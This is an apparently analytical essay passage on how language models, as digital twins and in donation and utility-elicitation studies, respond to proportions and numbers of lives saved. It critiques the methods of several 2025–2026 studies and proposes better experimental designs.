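Toubia and colleagues took both questions from a 2008 paper by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In one, participants read that many people are at risk of dying in a type of car fire and that every car could have a built-in extinguisher for about $300. In the plain version, called *Proportion dominance 1A* in the dataset's documentation, the extinguishers would save "the 150 people who would otherwise die every year". In another version they would save "98% of the 150 people", and in a third, *Proportion dominance 1C*, 95%. Participants rate the statement "I would be supportive of this requirement" on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly".

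In the other question, participants imagine buying their first car after university. For $500 they can add a new seatbelt that would save all, 98% or 95% of the 500 drivers a year who are in a type of head-on collision. The appendix to *Twin-2K-500* gives this question the same five-point scale, but the survey file, *Proportion dominance 2A*, has six options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The six-point scale must be correct, because some models' average ratings are close to 6.

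Each participant saw one version of each question, so this is separate evaluation. In the value functions, N stays at 150 or 500 while s falls slightly, from 150 to 147 to 142.5 (not a whole number of people) or from 500 to 490 to 475. Absolute, relative and loss-based functions all give the plain version the highest value. A purely proportional function lowers the value by 2% and 5%, and a loss-based function with the square root lowers the extinguisher's value by 14% and 22%. If readers take the 150 to be everyone at risk, none of these functions could explain people rating the percentage versions higher. A reader who instead compares the 150 with the unspecified "substantial number" at risk in the opening sentence may picture a small share.

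People rated the percentage versions about a quarter to a third of a point higher than the plain versions, a small difference that held two weeks later. For the extinguisher, the averages were 4.03 for the plain version, 4.29 for 98% and 4.30 for 95%, and two weeks later they were 3.97, 4.22 and 4.27. For the seatbelt, they were 4.44, 4.75 and 4.74, and two weeks later 4.44, 4.76 and 4.79. This fits the finding by Slovic and colleagues that people support an airport-safety measure more when it is said to save 98% of 150 lives than when it is said to save 150 lives.

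The 98% and 95% versions produced almost the same result, although the 95% version should have done slightly worse if participants were judging the rescue by its share. Perhaps participants read both as "nearly all". The gap between the plain and percentage versions shows that a percentage helps people see a number as large, but it is weak evidence of how much weight they give to each additional percentage point.

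### Six models on the same questions

Toubia and colleagues report that the GPT-4.1-mini twins reproduced the human result, but they scored the extinguisher and seatbelt questions together with a third question about a gamble. The documentation's *Introduction* lists the first two as "Proportion dominance" and the gamble separately as "Less is More", while the published analysis puts all three under "Less is More". In the gamble, a player has a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise wins nothing, loses 5 cents or loses 25 cents, depending on the version. People find it more attractive with a small loss than with none, apparently because the loss makes the $9 look good. The paper's table of replications has a single tick for all three questions, although it gives the two anchoring questions separate marks.

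Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models the same tasks and the same people's profiles. The models were DeepSeek's V3-0324, V3.1 and V4-Flash; Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max; Google's Gemma-4-31B-it; and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each twin, meaning a model given one person's profile, answered each question once, without step-by-step reasoning and at the provider's default temperature.

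Zhang and Ma's supplementary table labels the three questions only by number, but they can be identified from the human results. The averages in the first row (2.06, 2.89 and 2.86) match the gamble question, and those in the second (4.03, 4.29 and 4.30) match the extinguisher question. The averages in the third (4.31, 4.67 and 4.67) differ slightly from those for the seatbelt question in *Twin-2K-500*, but the test statistic is the same (F = 11.2). The two teams probably coded the same answers differently. The human seatbelt gap is 0.36 in Zhang and Ma's figures and about 0.31 in those of Toubia and colleagues.

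The table below gives the average rating of each plain version and the amount by which the 98% and 95% versions exceeded it.

| Who answered | Extinguisher, plain (1–5) | 98% | 95% | Seatbelt, plain (1–6) | 98% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.03 | +0.26 | +0.27 | 4.31 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 4.42 | +0.12 | +0.14 | 5.16 | +0.20 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.54 | +0.05 | +0.09 | 5.09 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
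| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 4.03 | +0.27 | +0.25 | 4.26 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 4.93 | +0.06 | +0.07 | 5.90 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 3.91 | +0.47 | +0.42 | 5.19 | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 3.99 | +0.39 | +0.33 |

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question, the model favoured the percentages by a statistically significant margin, as humans did. The exception was DeepSeek V4-Flash on the seatbelt question, which showed no significant difference. On the extinguisher question, Gemma's gap is about 1.7 times the human gap, while those of DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b are less than a third of the human gap. If about a third of the 2,058 human participants saw each version, the published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.11 points for the human extinguisher gap and 0.17 for the human seatbelt gap. Gemma's seatbelt gap of about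 0.20 is therefore not clearly different from the human 0.36, but its extinguisher gap is clearly larger than the human one.

Results on the two questions differ most for DeepSeek V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. V4-Flash matches people almost exactly on the extinguisher question, including the average for the plain version, but shows no gap on the seatbelt question. gpt-oss-120b has a seatbelt gap the size of the human one and a much smaller gap on the extinguisher question. If both questions measured one fixed habit of judging rescues by the share of lives saved, a model should do about equally well on both. But the extinguisher question is about a rule for everyone, while the seatbelt question is about spending $500 on one's own safety, so a twin may answer the seatbelt question mostly from what the profile reveals about the person's money.

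As with people, the models' ratings did not differ consistently between the 98% and 95% versions. The 98% version scored higher in four of the 12 combinations, the 95% version scored higher in six, and they tied in the other two. The largest difference was 0.07 points.

### Answers at the top of the scale

Qwen 2.5 Max's small gaps do not show that it is less sensitive to percentages than people are, because its twins rated even the plain versions near the top of the scale. They gave the plain extinguisher an average of 4.93 out of 5 and the 95% version 5.00, so the gap of 0.07 was the largest possible. The plain seatbelt averaged 5.90 out of 6, which left room for a gap of at most 0.10, and the gap was 0.07. With so little room, a strong preference for percentages would look the same as a weak one.

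A statistical test can also make Qwen's tiny gap look impressive. Qwen's F statistic for the extinguisher is 36.9, against 13.8 for people, although its gap is only a quarter as large. F compares the differences between versions with the spread of answers within each version, and Qwen's twins hardly differed from one another. The published figures imply a spread (standard deviation) of about 1.1 points among people and 0.16 among Qwen's twins. A significant result for a set of twins may therefore mean only that a thousand or more copies of one model gave nearly identical answers.

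The two older DeepSeek models also started high, which left their ratings less room to rise. Dividing each gap by the distance from the plain average to the top of the scale roughly corrects for this. People's gaps are then 27% of the available room for the extinguisher and 21% for the seatbelt, compared with 22% and 27% for DeepSeek V3-0324 and 15% and 21% for V3.1. By this measure, both models are close to people, and the raw gaps understate their sensitivity. The correction treats every step on the scale as equal, which may not be true. It also does not explain the inconsistent results of the other two models, because V4-Flash had 1.74 points of room on the seatbelt and gpt-oss-120b had 0.83 on the extinguisher.

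### One score for three questions

Zhang and Ma conclude that the DeepSeek models did not show the "Less is More" effect. For V3-0324 and V3.1, this conclusion is based on the gamble item. Both models rated the gamble lower when it included a small loss, the opposite of what people did, but they gave higher ratings to the percentage versions of the extinguisher and the seatbelt. Someone who read only the task's name and the overall conclusion would wrongly infer that these models ignore percentages when they judge rescues.

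Averaging the gaps across all three questions hides how the models differ on the two questions about lives. The average gap is 0.48 for people, 0.03 for DeepSeek V3-0324 and 0.59 for Qwen 2.5 Max, which makes Qwen appear more biased than people and V3-0324 appear unbiased. But Qwen's average comes almost entirely from the gamble, where its gap was 1.63 points. Its gaps on the questions about lives add up to 0.14, while V3-0324's add up to 0.36. V3-0324's average is near zero because its negative gap on the gamble cancels most of that 0.36.

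The single tick for GPT-4.1-mini has the same weakness, since the gamble could account for much of it. Accuracy scores do not help either. They measure how close each twin's answer is to its own person's answer, so a model can score well by staying near the middle of people's answers in every version. On the three questions together, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy of the six models (72.2%) and DeepSeek V3-0324 the highest (75.8%), yet gpt-oss-120b came closest to people on the seatbelt gap.

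### Trays and denominators

The survey also tests the opposite mistake, denominator neglect, which means judging a chance by the number of winning outcomes and overlooking the total. Participants choose between a small tray of marbles and a large one that holds more winning marbles but gives worse odds. Toubia and colleagues report that 36% of people chose the large tray and that the GPT-4.1-mini twins also reproduced this error.

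Zhang and Ma write that no model showed denominator neglect, or that only DeepSeek V4-Flash did, depending on how one reads their sentence. Their supplementary table contradicts both readings. Among people, 36% chose the large tray, compared with 87% of Qwen's twins, 99% of Gemma's and 43% of V4-Flash's. The share was 1% or less only for DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. The accuracy figures support the table, since Gemma's twins matched their people on this question 35.9% of the time, as expected if nearly every twin chose the large tray.

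The text and table may differ because of the test that Zhang and Ma used. The table gives Qwen and Gemma a p-value of 1, which would fit a one-sided test of whether fewer than half of the twins chose the large tray, as fewer than half of people did. A model whose twins almost always mistakenly chose the large tray would fail that test and might then count as not showing the human pattern.

Whether a model's twins followed the odds in the tray question was not clearly related to how they responded to percentages of lives. Gemma's twins nearly always ignored the odds, yet they had the largest percentage gap on the extinguisher. The gpt-oss-120b twins followed the odds and had the largest gap on the seatbelt. Six models are too few to establish a relationship, but these results do not support the idea that a model responds to proportions the same way in every question.

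### The same benefit against a larger starting point

Unlike the extinguisher and seatbelt questions, two other questions in the survey keep the size of the benefit constant and change the total it comes out of.

One item is about money. Participants can save $10 on either a $30 calculator or a $250 jacket by driving ten minutes to another shop, so the saving is a third of the calculator's price but 4% of the jacket's. The other item is about the participant's own risk of death. In one version, the participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a fatal disease, and an injection removes the risk entirely. In the other, the injection lowers the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The injection reduces the risk by 1 in 1,000 in both versions, but that is all of the risk in the first and a quarter of it in the second. Participants chose the most they would pay from ten amounts, numbered from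 1 ($10), 2 ($100), 3 ($1,000) and 4 ($10,000) up to 10 ($5 million or more).

| Who answered | Would drive to save $10: calculator v jacket | Average price step: whole risk v a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% v 34% | 3.27 v 2.20 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 93% v 18% | 3.00 v 2.27 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% v 26% | 3.00 v 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 79% v 55% | 4.49 v 3.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 100% v 99% | 7.48 v 5.89 |
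| Gemma-4-31B-it | 67% v 5% | 3.48 v 2.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67% v 49% | 3.74 v 1.82 |

All six models put a higher price on the injection that removed the whole risk. The difference of about one step is large, since each of the first three steps on the price scale multiplies the amount by ten. An absolute value function predicts no difference. Relative and loss-based functions both predict the higher price, so the result fits a reference-group effect but does not show which formula explains it.

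The money question gave more mixed results. The difference was 40 points in humans, but 75 in DeepSeek V3-0324, 67 in V3.1 and 62 in Gemma. DeepSeek V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b showed a smaller difference than humans, in the same direction. Qwen again showed a ceiling effect, because nearly all of its twins would drive for either product.

Of the results in the two studies, these come closest to a test with the benefit held constant, and they suggest that twins respond to the starting point. But neither question is about saving other people. The injection protects only the participant, and ending the danger brings a peace of mind that reducing it does not. A person could pay more for certainty and still value 10 lives equally in a group of 10 and a group of 40. The money question also changes both the product and the price.

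### Imitating a person and answering as a model

None of these results settles how a model itself values lives, because the models were told to answer as someone else. A twin's rating is a prediction of how a particular American would answer. People rate the 98% version higher, so a good prediction includes that gap even if the model, asked directly, would rate the rescues equally. A model's twins may also show no gap because the model predicts people badly, even if the model itself would rate the 98% version higher.

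The twins did not capture individual people well, which makes the figures even harder to interpret. On the three "Less is More" questions, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins ran from 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.16 for DeepSeek V3-0324, so people who gave higher ratings had twins whose ratings were only slightly higher. Zhang and Ma report much higher correlations within each person, from 0.78 to 0.98. With only three questions, though, a twin gets a high correlation just by rating the gamble below the extinguisher and the seatbelt, as most people do. Each model's answers seem to reflect a generic survey respondent more than the person in the profile.

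That general idea may still include some of the model's own tendencies, and the two studies offer no way to tell which parts those are. A researcher could ask the same questions with and without the profile and compare the gaps. If the gap appeared only with the profile, the model would be imitating a human habit. If it appeared both times, the model would share the habit or be unable to set it aside. Each question would also need its own prompt. Zhang and Ma made one call to the model for each person, so a twin apparently met the extinguisher and seatbelt questions in the same prompt, and a percentage in one could affect how it read the other.

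Testing other wordings matters as much as removing the profile. Replacing "the 150 people" with "98% of the 150 people" adds a percentage, lowers the number of survivors by three and makes the total at risk explicit. A version with "100% of the 150 people" would save the same 150 as the plain text and add only the percentage. If its rating rose to the level of the 98% version, the wording would explain the gap between the plain and 98% versions. A version with "147 of the 150 people" would give the same share as the 98% version without a percentage.

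Neither Toubia and colleagues nor Zhang and Ma gave a model the refugee-camp design, and no survey question holds the number of other people's lives saved constant while varying the size of the group. A small change to the extinguisher question would do this. One version could save 150 of the 160 people who would otherwise die and another 150 of 15,000, which lowers the share from 94% to 1%. The five-point scale would have to be replaced, since Qwen's twins had already reached the top of it. Asking for the highest acceptable cost per car would leave more room for a difference.

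## Language models' responses when the number in need grows

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) varied the number of people in need and did not describe the rescue, whereas the surveys of digital twins kept the number at risk constant and changed how the text described the rescue. The study is about the identifiable victim effect, the preference for helping one known person over unnamed strangers. In ten experiments during March and April 2026, Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers from 16 models made by nine companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two of Meta's base models.

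### Five dollars for one child or three million

In the seventh experiment, the model is told that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and may donate any part of it to Save the Children, for famine relief in southern Africa and Ethiopia. It reads a short description of the children in need, then chooses a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5. The prompt doesn't explain what a dollar buys. Raiyan told the models to answer "as a person would", so a model's donation, like a digital twin's rating, may be a prediction of what people do.

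The number of children was 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000. Each number appeared both alone and with a comparison, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. Across 2,492 answers, the average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million, a difference of about one standard deviation of the gifts. The comparisons raised gifts modestly at the two largest numbers but didn't remove the decline.

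Raiyan then fitted two formulas to the gifts. One used the logarithm of the number of children and accounted for 6% of the variation (R² = 0.060), while the other used the number itself and accounted for 2% (R² = 0.020). Raiyan takes the logarithm's better fit as a sign of psychophysical numbing, but the logarithm was almost certain to fit better. When the largest number is three million, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are almost the same point on an ordinary scale, so a straight line mostly compares three million with everything else. If gifts fell between one child and ten and then stayed level, the logarithm would still account for about eight times as much of the variation in the averages. Raiyan also describes the averages as falling roughly evenly with each tenfold increase, which is better evidence of a gradual decline than the comparison of the two formulas.

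The number of children accounted for 33% of the variation in LLaMA 3 70B's responses and none of the variation in those of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Granite's result may be a ceiling effect, because in the study's first experiment it gave an average of $5.00 to named children and $4.90 to millions described by statistics. Qwen gave $4.29 and $3.40 in that experiment, so it could have given more, which makes its result more informative.

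Raiyan ran the prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, got nearly identical average gifts ($2.84 and $2.87), and concluded that the numbing curve is stable. But the curve's slope could differ between temperatures even if the average gift doesn't. In the first experiment, GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at temperature 0 and the millions described by statistics at 0.7.

### A name as well as a number

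In the plain version, the single child is a 6-year-old named Amara, while the 100,000 children are described only by their number. Some of the decline may therefore come from losing a name and an age. The first experiment found average gifts of $4.06 for a child's story and $3.79 for statistics about millions. That gap is about twice the average that a meta-analysis found in people, although Raiyan notes that a large later replication with people found no effect in hypothetical donations.

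In another of Raiyan's experiments, adding details about a child didn't have a consistent effect on the average gift. Adding an age to a bare description raised it by 38 cents. Adding gender, name and home town brought it back down to $3.27, and a full life story raised it to $3.62. It is therefore hard to estimate how much of Amara's $3.29 is due to her name and age.

In the eighth experiment, the models could give part of their $5 towards medical treatment for one child or for a group of eight, and the text gave one of four levels of detail about the children. With no details, one child received $3.33 on average and the group $3.13. When every child had a name, an age and a short description, one child received $3.598 and the group $3.594. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect". It differs from the human preference for one child over eight, which the experiment was designed to replicate.

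### Why a gift doesn't measure the value of lives saved

Of the tests on language models, Raiyan's seventh experiment most resembles the refugee-camp experiment, because N grows by a factor of three million while the model always has the same $5 to give. But the students who judged the refugee camps knew that each water programme would save 4,500 people, whereas Raiyan's models knew how many children were hungry and had to guess how many a gift would help. Just as prompts that omit N give no estimate of β, prompts that omit s do not show whether a smaller gift reflects a lower value for each life or an expectation that fewer lives would be saved.

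The fixed budget adds a further difficulty, since $5 meets a smaller share of the need as N grows. Amara could receive the whole $5, but three million children would get about one six-thousandth of a cent each. The budget also hides any preference for giving more than $5. A model that gave $3.29 for one child would have to give $32.90 for ten to keep its donation proportional to the need.

Raiyan considers it rational for gifts to rise with the number of victims. That makes sense for a programme that helps all of them, but a $5 gift may feed the same few children whether a famine affects a thousand people or three million. An absolute value function, which depends only on the number of lives saved, would then value the gift equally in both cases and predict the same donation. Qwen's "total scale neglect" and the equal gifts to one child and to eight might therefore both come from a model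 that counted lives perfectly.

There are three main possible explanations for a model giving less as the number in need grows. It may value saving the same few children less when millions of others are in need. It may instead expect $5 to save fewer children in a huge famine, for instance because overheads use up small sums, in which case it may still value each rescue the same. Or the number may have no influence at all, and the model may give less because the appeal describes a crowd instead of a named child.

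Adding one sentence to the prompt would distinguish between these readings: "Each dollar you give will save one of these children, who will otherwise die." The experiment would start with ten unnamed children, so that $5 could save five of 10 or five of 3,000,000. A version in which each dollar saves two children would test whether the model responds to the number saved. The table gives the predictions for a model that can still raise its gift and gives more when each dollar does more.

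| What drives the gift | Original prompt, as N grows from 10 | Each dollar saves one child, as N grows | Each dollar saves two children instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small share seems worth less | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| $5 seems futile in a large famine | Falls | Flat | Rises |
| Numbers have no influence | Flat | Flat | No change |
| Lives saved count, whatever N is | Flat | Flat | Rises |

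A continued fall in the third column would be a reference-group effect in the sense of the human experiments.

Comparisons to things like a football stadium raised gifts, though they changed neither the number of children nor the share that $5 can help. This suggests that large numbers have little effect until something makes them concrete. The eight described children received as much as one child did, even though $5 covers a smaller part of their treatment, which is some evidence against a drop-in-the-bucket effect. But eight sad stories may also have more emotional pull than one, which could have cancelled out that effect. Raiyan also asked for a brief explanation with each answer, so counting how many mention that $5 won't go far would be a simple check. However, the model wrote its explanation after the amount, so the explanation may be a justification rather than the cause.

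### Other tests that vary the scale of a need or a harm

Tests of this kind go back at least to 2023, when an informal experiment asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo what percentage of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose a day of work a week. The model suggested the same range for every problem that affected more than a quarter of the workforce. When the experimenter asked all the questions in a single chat, starting with the smallest problem, the suggested spending kept rising as the problem grew. The size of the workforce never changed, so the experiment did not test the effect of reference-group size (N).

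Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a similar effect of context with money. They asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted a power law to the ratings. Two models, gpt-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, answered in every format. When each amount had its own prompt, the exponents were about 0.16 to 0.20, so a tenfold increase in money made the rating only about one and a half times as large. When one prompt contained all the amounts, the exponents rose to 0.87 to 0.98, close to proportional. Showing the models their own earlier ratings gave results in between.

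Raiyan, whose models also included Kimi K2.5, showed the models only one number of children at a time. A weak response to the number in that format may not carry over to a direct comparison. But even when models can compare, they do not always give more to the larger group. When Raiyan let them split the $5 between a girl called Rokia and a fund for a food crisis affecting millions, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28 on average, and kept the rest.

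Economists use scope tests to check whether people will pay at least as much for more of a good as for less of it. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, ran such tests on six models with a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household of four whether to vote for a cleaner-water policy at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. One policy covered the local river basin, and another covered a region about 25 times larger that included it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest models, never put a lower price on the larger region in the comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower price on it in five of eight comparisons. Two smaller models recommended voting yes at almost any tax, so their answers implied no price in most cases.

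A model can pass these tests even if it responds very weakly to size. For the policy that raised water quality by one level everywhere, at a household income of $75,000, making the area 25 times larger raised the estimated price that the models recommended paying by about 27%, from $1,155 to $1,463 for Sonnet 5 and from $1,623 to $2,066 for Terra. A household may reasonably care most about the water near its home, and people in the original survey would pay slightly less for the region ($300) than for their local basin ($316). The survey involves no lives and no group at risk. Each policy improves all the water in its area, so the amount improved and the total always grow together.

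*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether models would sacrifice some people to save others, with ratios of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemma was presented as text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio improved, and LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When it was presented as an image, responses often varied less with the ratio. These models respond to numbers of lives, at least in text, but the design does not separate the effect of the number saved from that of the share saved. If the ratios stand for one person and ten, acting saves 1 of 11 people at one extreme and 10 of 11 at the other, so the number and the share rise together.

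*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of businesses such as farms and hospitals. In each scenario, the model chooses between an action that meets its business goal but harms people and a safe one that misses the goal. The harm is explicitly described as affecting either 5% or 15% of a group, for example through minor injuries to farm workers. All the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, avoided the harmful action more often at 15%.

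The designers did not vary the size of the group systematically, so a higher percentage means both more victims and a larger share of the group. Stating the size of the workforce would separate the two, because 5% of 3,000 workers and 15% of 1,000 workers are both 150 people.

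## Value functions fitted to language models' choices about lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate a numerical value for each outcome. By these estimates, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The outcomes about lives state how many people a rescue saves but not how many are at risk. The fitted values therefore show how a model's preferences change with the number saved, but they cannot show directly whether the model also considers the share of those at risk who are saved.

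### From choices to utilities

Each prompt contains two outcomes described as observations about the world, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply only "A" or "B". The main set of 500 outcomes ranges from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. In the experiments about lives, each outcome specifies a group and a number of people, such as 1,000 people from a named country saved from terminal illness.

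The researchers asked the model about each pair ten times in each order. The order matters because GPT-4o tends to answer "A" when it has no clear preference. When offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts a constant "A" as an even split between the two options.

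The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. An algorithm starts with a random selection, estimates the outcomes' values, and then adds pairs whose outcomes seem close in value and have been compared least. By default, it uses about 9,000 pairs for 500 outcomes, or 7% of the total.

A Thurstonian utility model turns the choices into numbers. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks x over y whenever x happens to draw the higher utility, so

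P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the two means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. A computer adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

The researchers then test the utilities on pairs they left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and four lists of outcomes, one each about religions, animals, countries and policies. Accuracy averaged 94.4% across the 28 results and was never below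 88.9%, so the choices follow a consistent order.

### A curve over the number saved

For each group X, Mazeika and colleagues draw a curve through the utilities of saving different numbers of its members:

U_X(s) = a_X × ln(s) + b_X

Here s, rather than the original N, denotes the number of people saved, to distinguish it from the number at risk. The intercept b is the utility of saving one person. Each tenfold increase in s adds 2.3 × a to utility, where a is the slope.

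They report that this curve often fits very well, and illustrate it with GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing given to particular individuals. They drop any group whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05, a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. The published curves therefore fit well partly because they exclude groups that fit poorly.

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as one life in another. If two groups share the same slope, then setting their utilities equal gives

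s_X / s_Y = exp[(b_Y − b_X) / a]

If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the starting number of lives. The researchers therefore combine comparisons in both directions, so that the rate from X to Y is always the inverse of the rate from Y to X.

As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.6 for both countries, b is 0 for Japan and −1.38 for the United States, and the variances of any two outcomes add up to 1. The exchange rate is then exp(1.38/0.6), or about 10 Americans per Japanese person. The model would save one Japanese person over one American in 92% of its answers. It would choose one Japanese person and ten Americans equally often, and would save 100 Americans over one Japanese person in 92% of its answers.

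GPT-4o also valued Chinese lives more than American ones and Pakistani lives more than Chinese ones, and it valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. These comparisons mostly reflect differences in b. Whether a model's choices are sensitive to proportions depends on how a and b change with the number at risk.

### What the flattening curve shows

On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. A model that values every life equally can produce this curve, because the scale of a Thurstonian utility comes from how consistently the model chooses. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that the thousandth life counts for less than the first.

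Under the logit rule used earlier to estimate α and β, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is α × ln(s_A/s_B). The choice depends on the logarithm of value, so the absolute function V = s^α gives a logarithmic curve for any α, including 1. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences determine a utility function only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order. The curve thus shows diminishing sensitivity in the choices, since each additional life changes them less, but it does not establish that value per life diminishes.

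Choices between gambles could separate the two. On their main set of outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger the model, the closer its utility for a gamble tended to be to the average utility of the possible results. If this also held for the curve over lives, a model would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a coin toss that saves either 1 or 100. A risk-neutral model that counted every life equally would prefer the coin toss, which saves 50.5 people on average.

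The slope also depends on which other outcomes are on the list. In Zhou and Ackerman's list of religions, the utility that Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro assigned to saving Muslims rose from −2.03 for one person to at least 2.19 for 1,000, or about 1.4 for each tenfold increase. In the list of animals, which included humans, the same model assigned 2.17 to saving one human and 2.69 to saving 60, or about 0.3 for each tenfold increase. The units of two separate fits need not match, but both lists ran from about −2 to between 2 and 3. One human ranked near the top of a list that included cockroaches and jellyfish, so 60 humans could not rank much higher.

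### The missing number at risk

Because the prompts do not state N, a model has to do without it or assume a value. The table shows how utility would grow with s under each value function, for two assumptions a model might make about N. Here γ is the exponent of the loss-based rule, and the last column assumes that s is much smaller than N.

| Value function | Everyone at risk is saved (N = s) | N is fixed, for example at the country's population |
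|---|---|---|
| Absolute | α × ln(s) | α × ln(s) |
| Mixed | (α − β) × ln(s) | α × ln(s) − β × ln(N) |
| Pure proportion | Flat | α × ln(s) − α × ln(N) |
| Loss-based | γ × ln(s) | About ln(s) − (1 − γ) × ln(N) |

Seven of the eight entries are straight lines in ln(s), so a good logarithmic fit is consistent with all seven. Zhou and Ackerman's data rule out the exception, a pure proportion rule applied by a model that assumes everyone at risk is saved. For each religion, species and country, they calculated the rank correlation between the number saved and its utility. It averaged 0.9998, and the lowest average for any model and list was 0.9979, so saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility.

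The fits show that these models respond to the number of lives saved. The fits are compatible with an absolute value function, a mixed one, a loss-based one, and even a purely proportional one in which N is the size of a large fixed group.

### Country size as a hidden reference group

A country's population is the most obvious fixed group that a model could assume. "Sixty people from Iceland" is a larger share of a nation than "sixty people from India", and a model might respond to that difference even though no one mentioned it. In the last column of the table, N changes only the intercept b, so a reference-group effect would appear in the exchange rates. Under the mixed rule,

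s_X / s_Y = (population of X / population of Y)^(β/α)

The United States has about 340 million people and Japan about 123 million, a ratio of 2.8. A purely proportional model would trade 2.8 American lives for one Japanese life, and a model with β/α of 0.5 would trade 1.7. GPT-4o's published rate of about ten would require a β/α above 2, but the ratio runs only from 0 for a pure count to 1 for a pure proportion. Population could therefore explain only a small part of the published rate. Proportional valuation would also rank Chinese lives below American ones, because China has about four times as many people, but Chinese lives ranked higher.

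The newer models Zhou and Ackerman tested do not show the expected advantage for smaller countries either. For each of the seven models, they list the three country outcomes with the highest utility and the three with the lowest. The top outcomes all save 60 people and the bottom ones all save one, so both number and nationality affect the list. If smaller countries had an advantage, they should appear often at the top and rarely at the bottom. Only one of the 21 top entries, Eswatini, has fewer than ten million people, compared with six of the 21 bottom entries, including Norway, Finland and the Maldives. The top entries are mostly large, poor countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia and Bangladesh. Saudi Arabia and Russia each appear at the bottom for five of the seven models. Poverty and reputation seem to matter more than population, but 42 extreme cases cannot rule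 out a smaller effect of population.

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman tested population as a predictor. The test would be a regression across countries of the form

b/a = constant − (β/α) × ln(population) + other predictors

The other predictors should include income per person and life expectancy, because a model may favour people with less access to treatment. They should also include some measure of how favourably the model describes each country's government. Without these, the low utility of Norwegian lives would count as evidence that models prefer large populations, when it may only reflect Norway's wealth.

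Using invented countries would avoid the problem of reputation. A prompt could describe a country with 2 million or 200 million inhabitants, of whom 1,000 or 20,000 have a fatal disease, and a programme that saves 500 of them. The patients are the group at risk, so if their number affected the model's choices while population was held constant, that would be a reference-group effect in the strict sense. If population alone had an effect, that would mean the model treats the rescue as a share of the nation, as some people seem to do when a road death is counted as one of a state's total.

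Data on more recent models do little to answer either question. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks countries for models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, using questions such as which country's growing influence the model would welcome more. These questions don't involve lives, so the answers provide neither a curve over the number saved nor an exchange rate in lives.

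### What happens to the people not chosen

An option that saves 600 Christians does not mention the 500 Muslims in the other option. One critic, who reran the published code, argued that a model might read the prompt as a choice between two pieces of news, with no indication that the group it does not choose will die. For example, news that someone in Nigeria survived malaria is good, but the same news about someone in the United States also suggests that malaria has spread there. A model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing an American life less.

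The critic rewrote the options so that each one also states who dies. Saving the 600 Christians now means that the 500 Muslims die, and vice versa. The table shows GPT-4o's exchange rates in the critic's own runs. Even with the original wording, these were lower than the published figures of about ten.

| Exchange rate in GPT-4o | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
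| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
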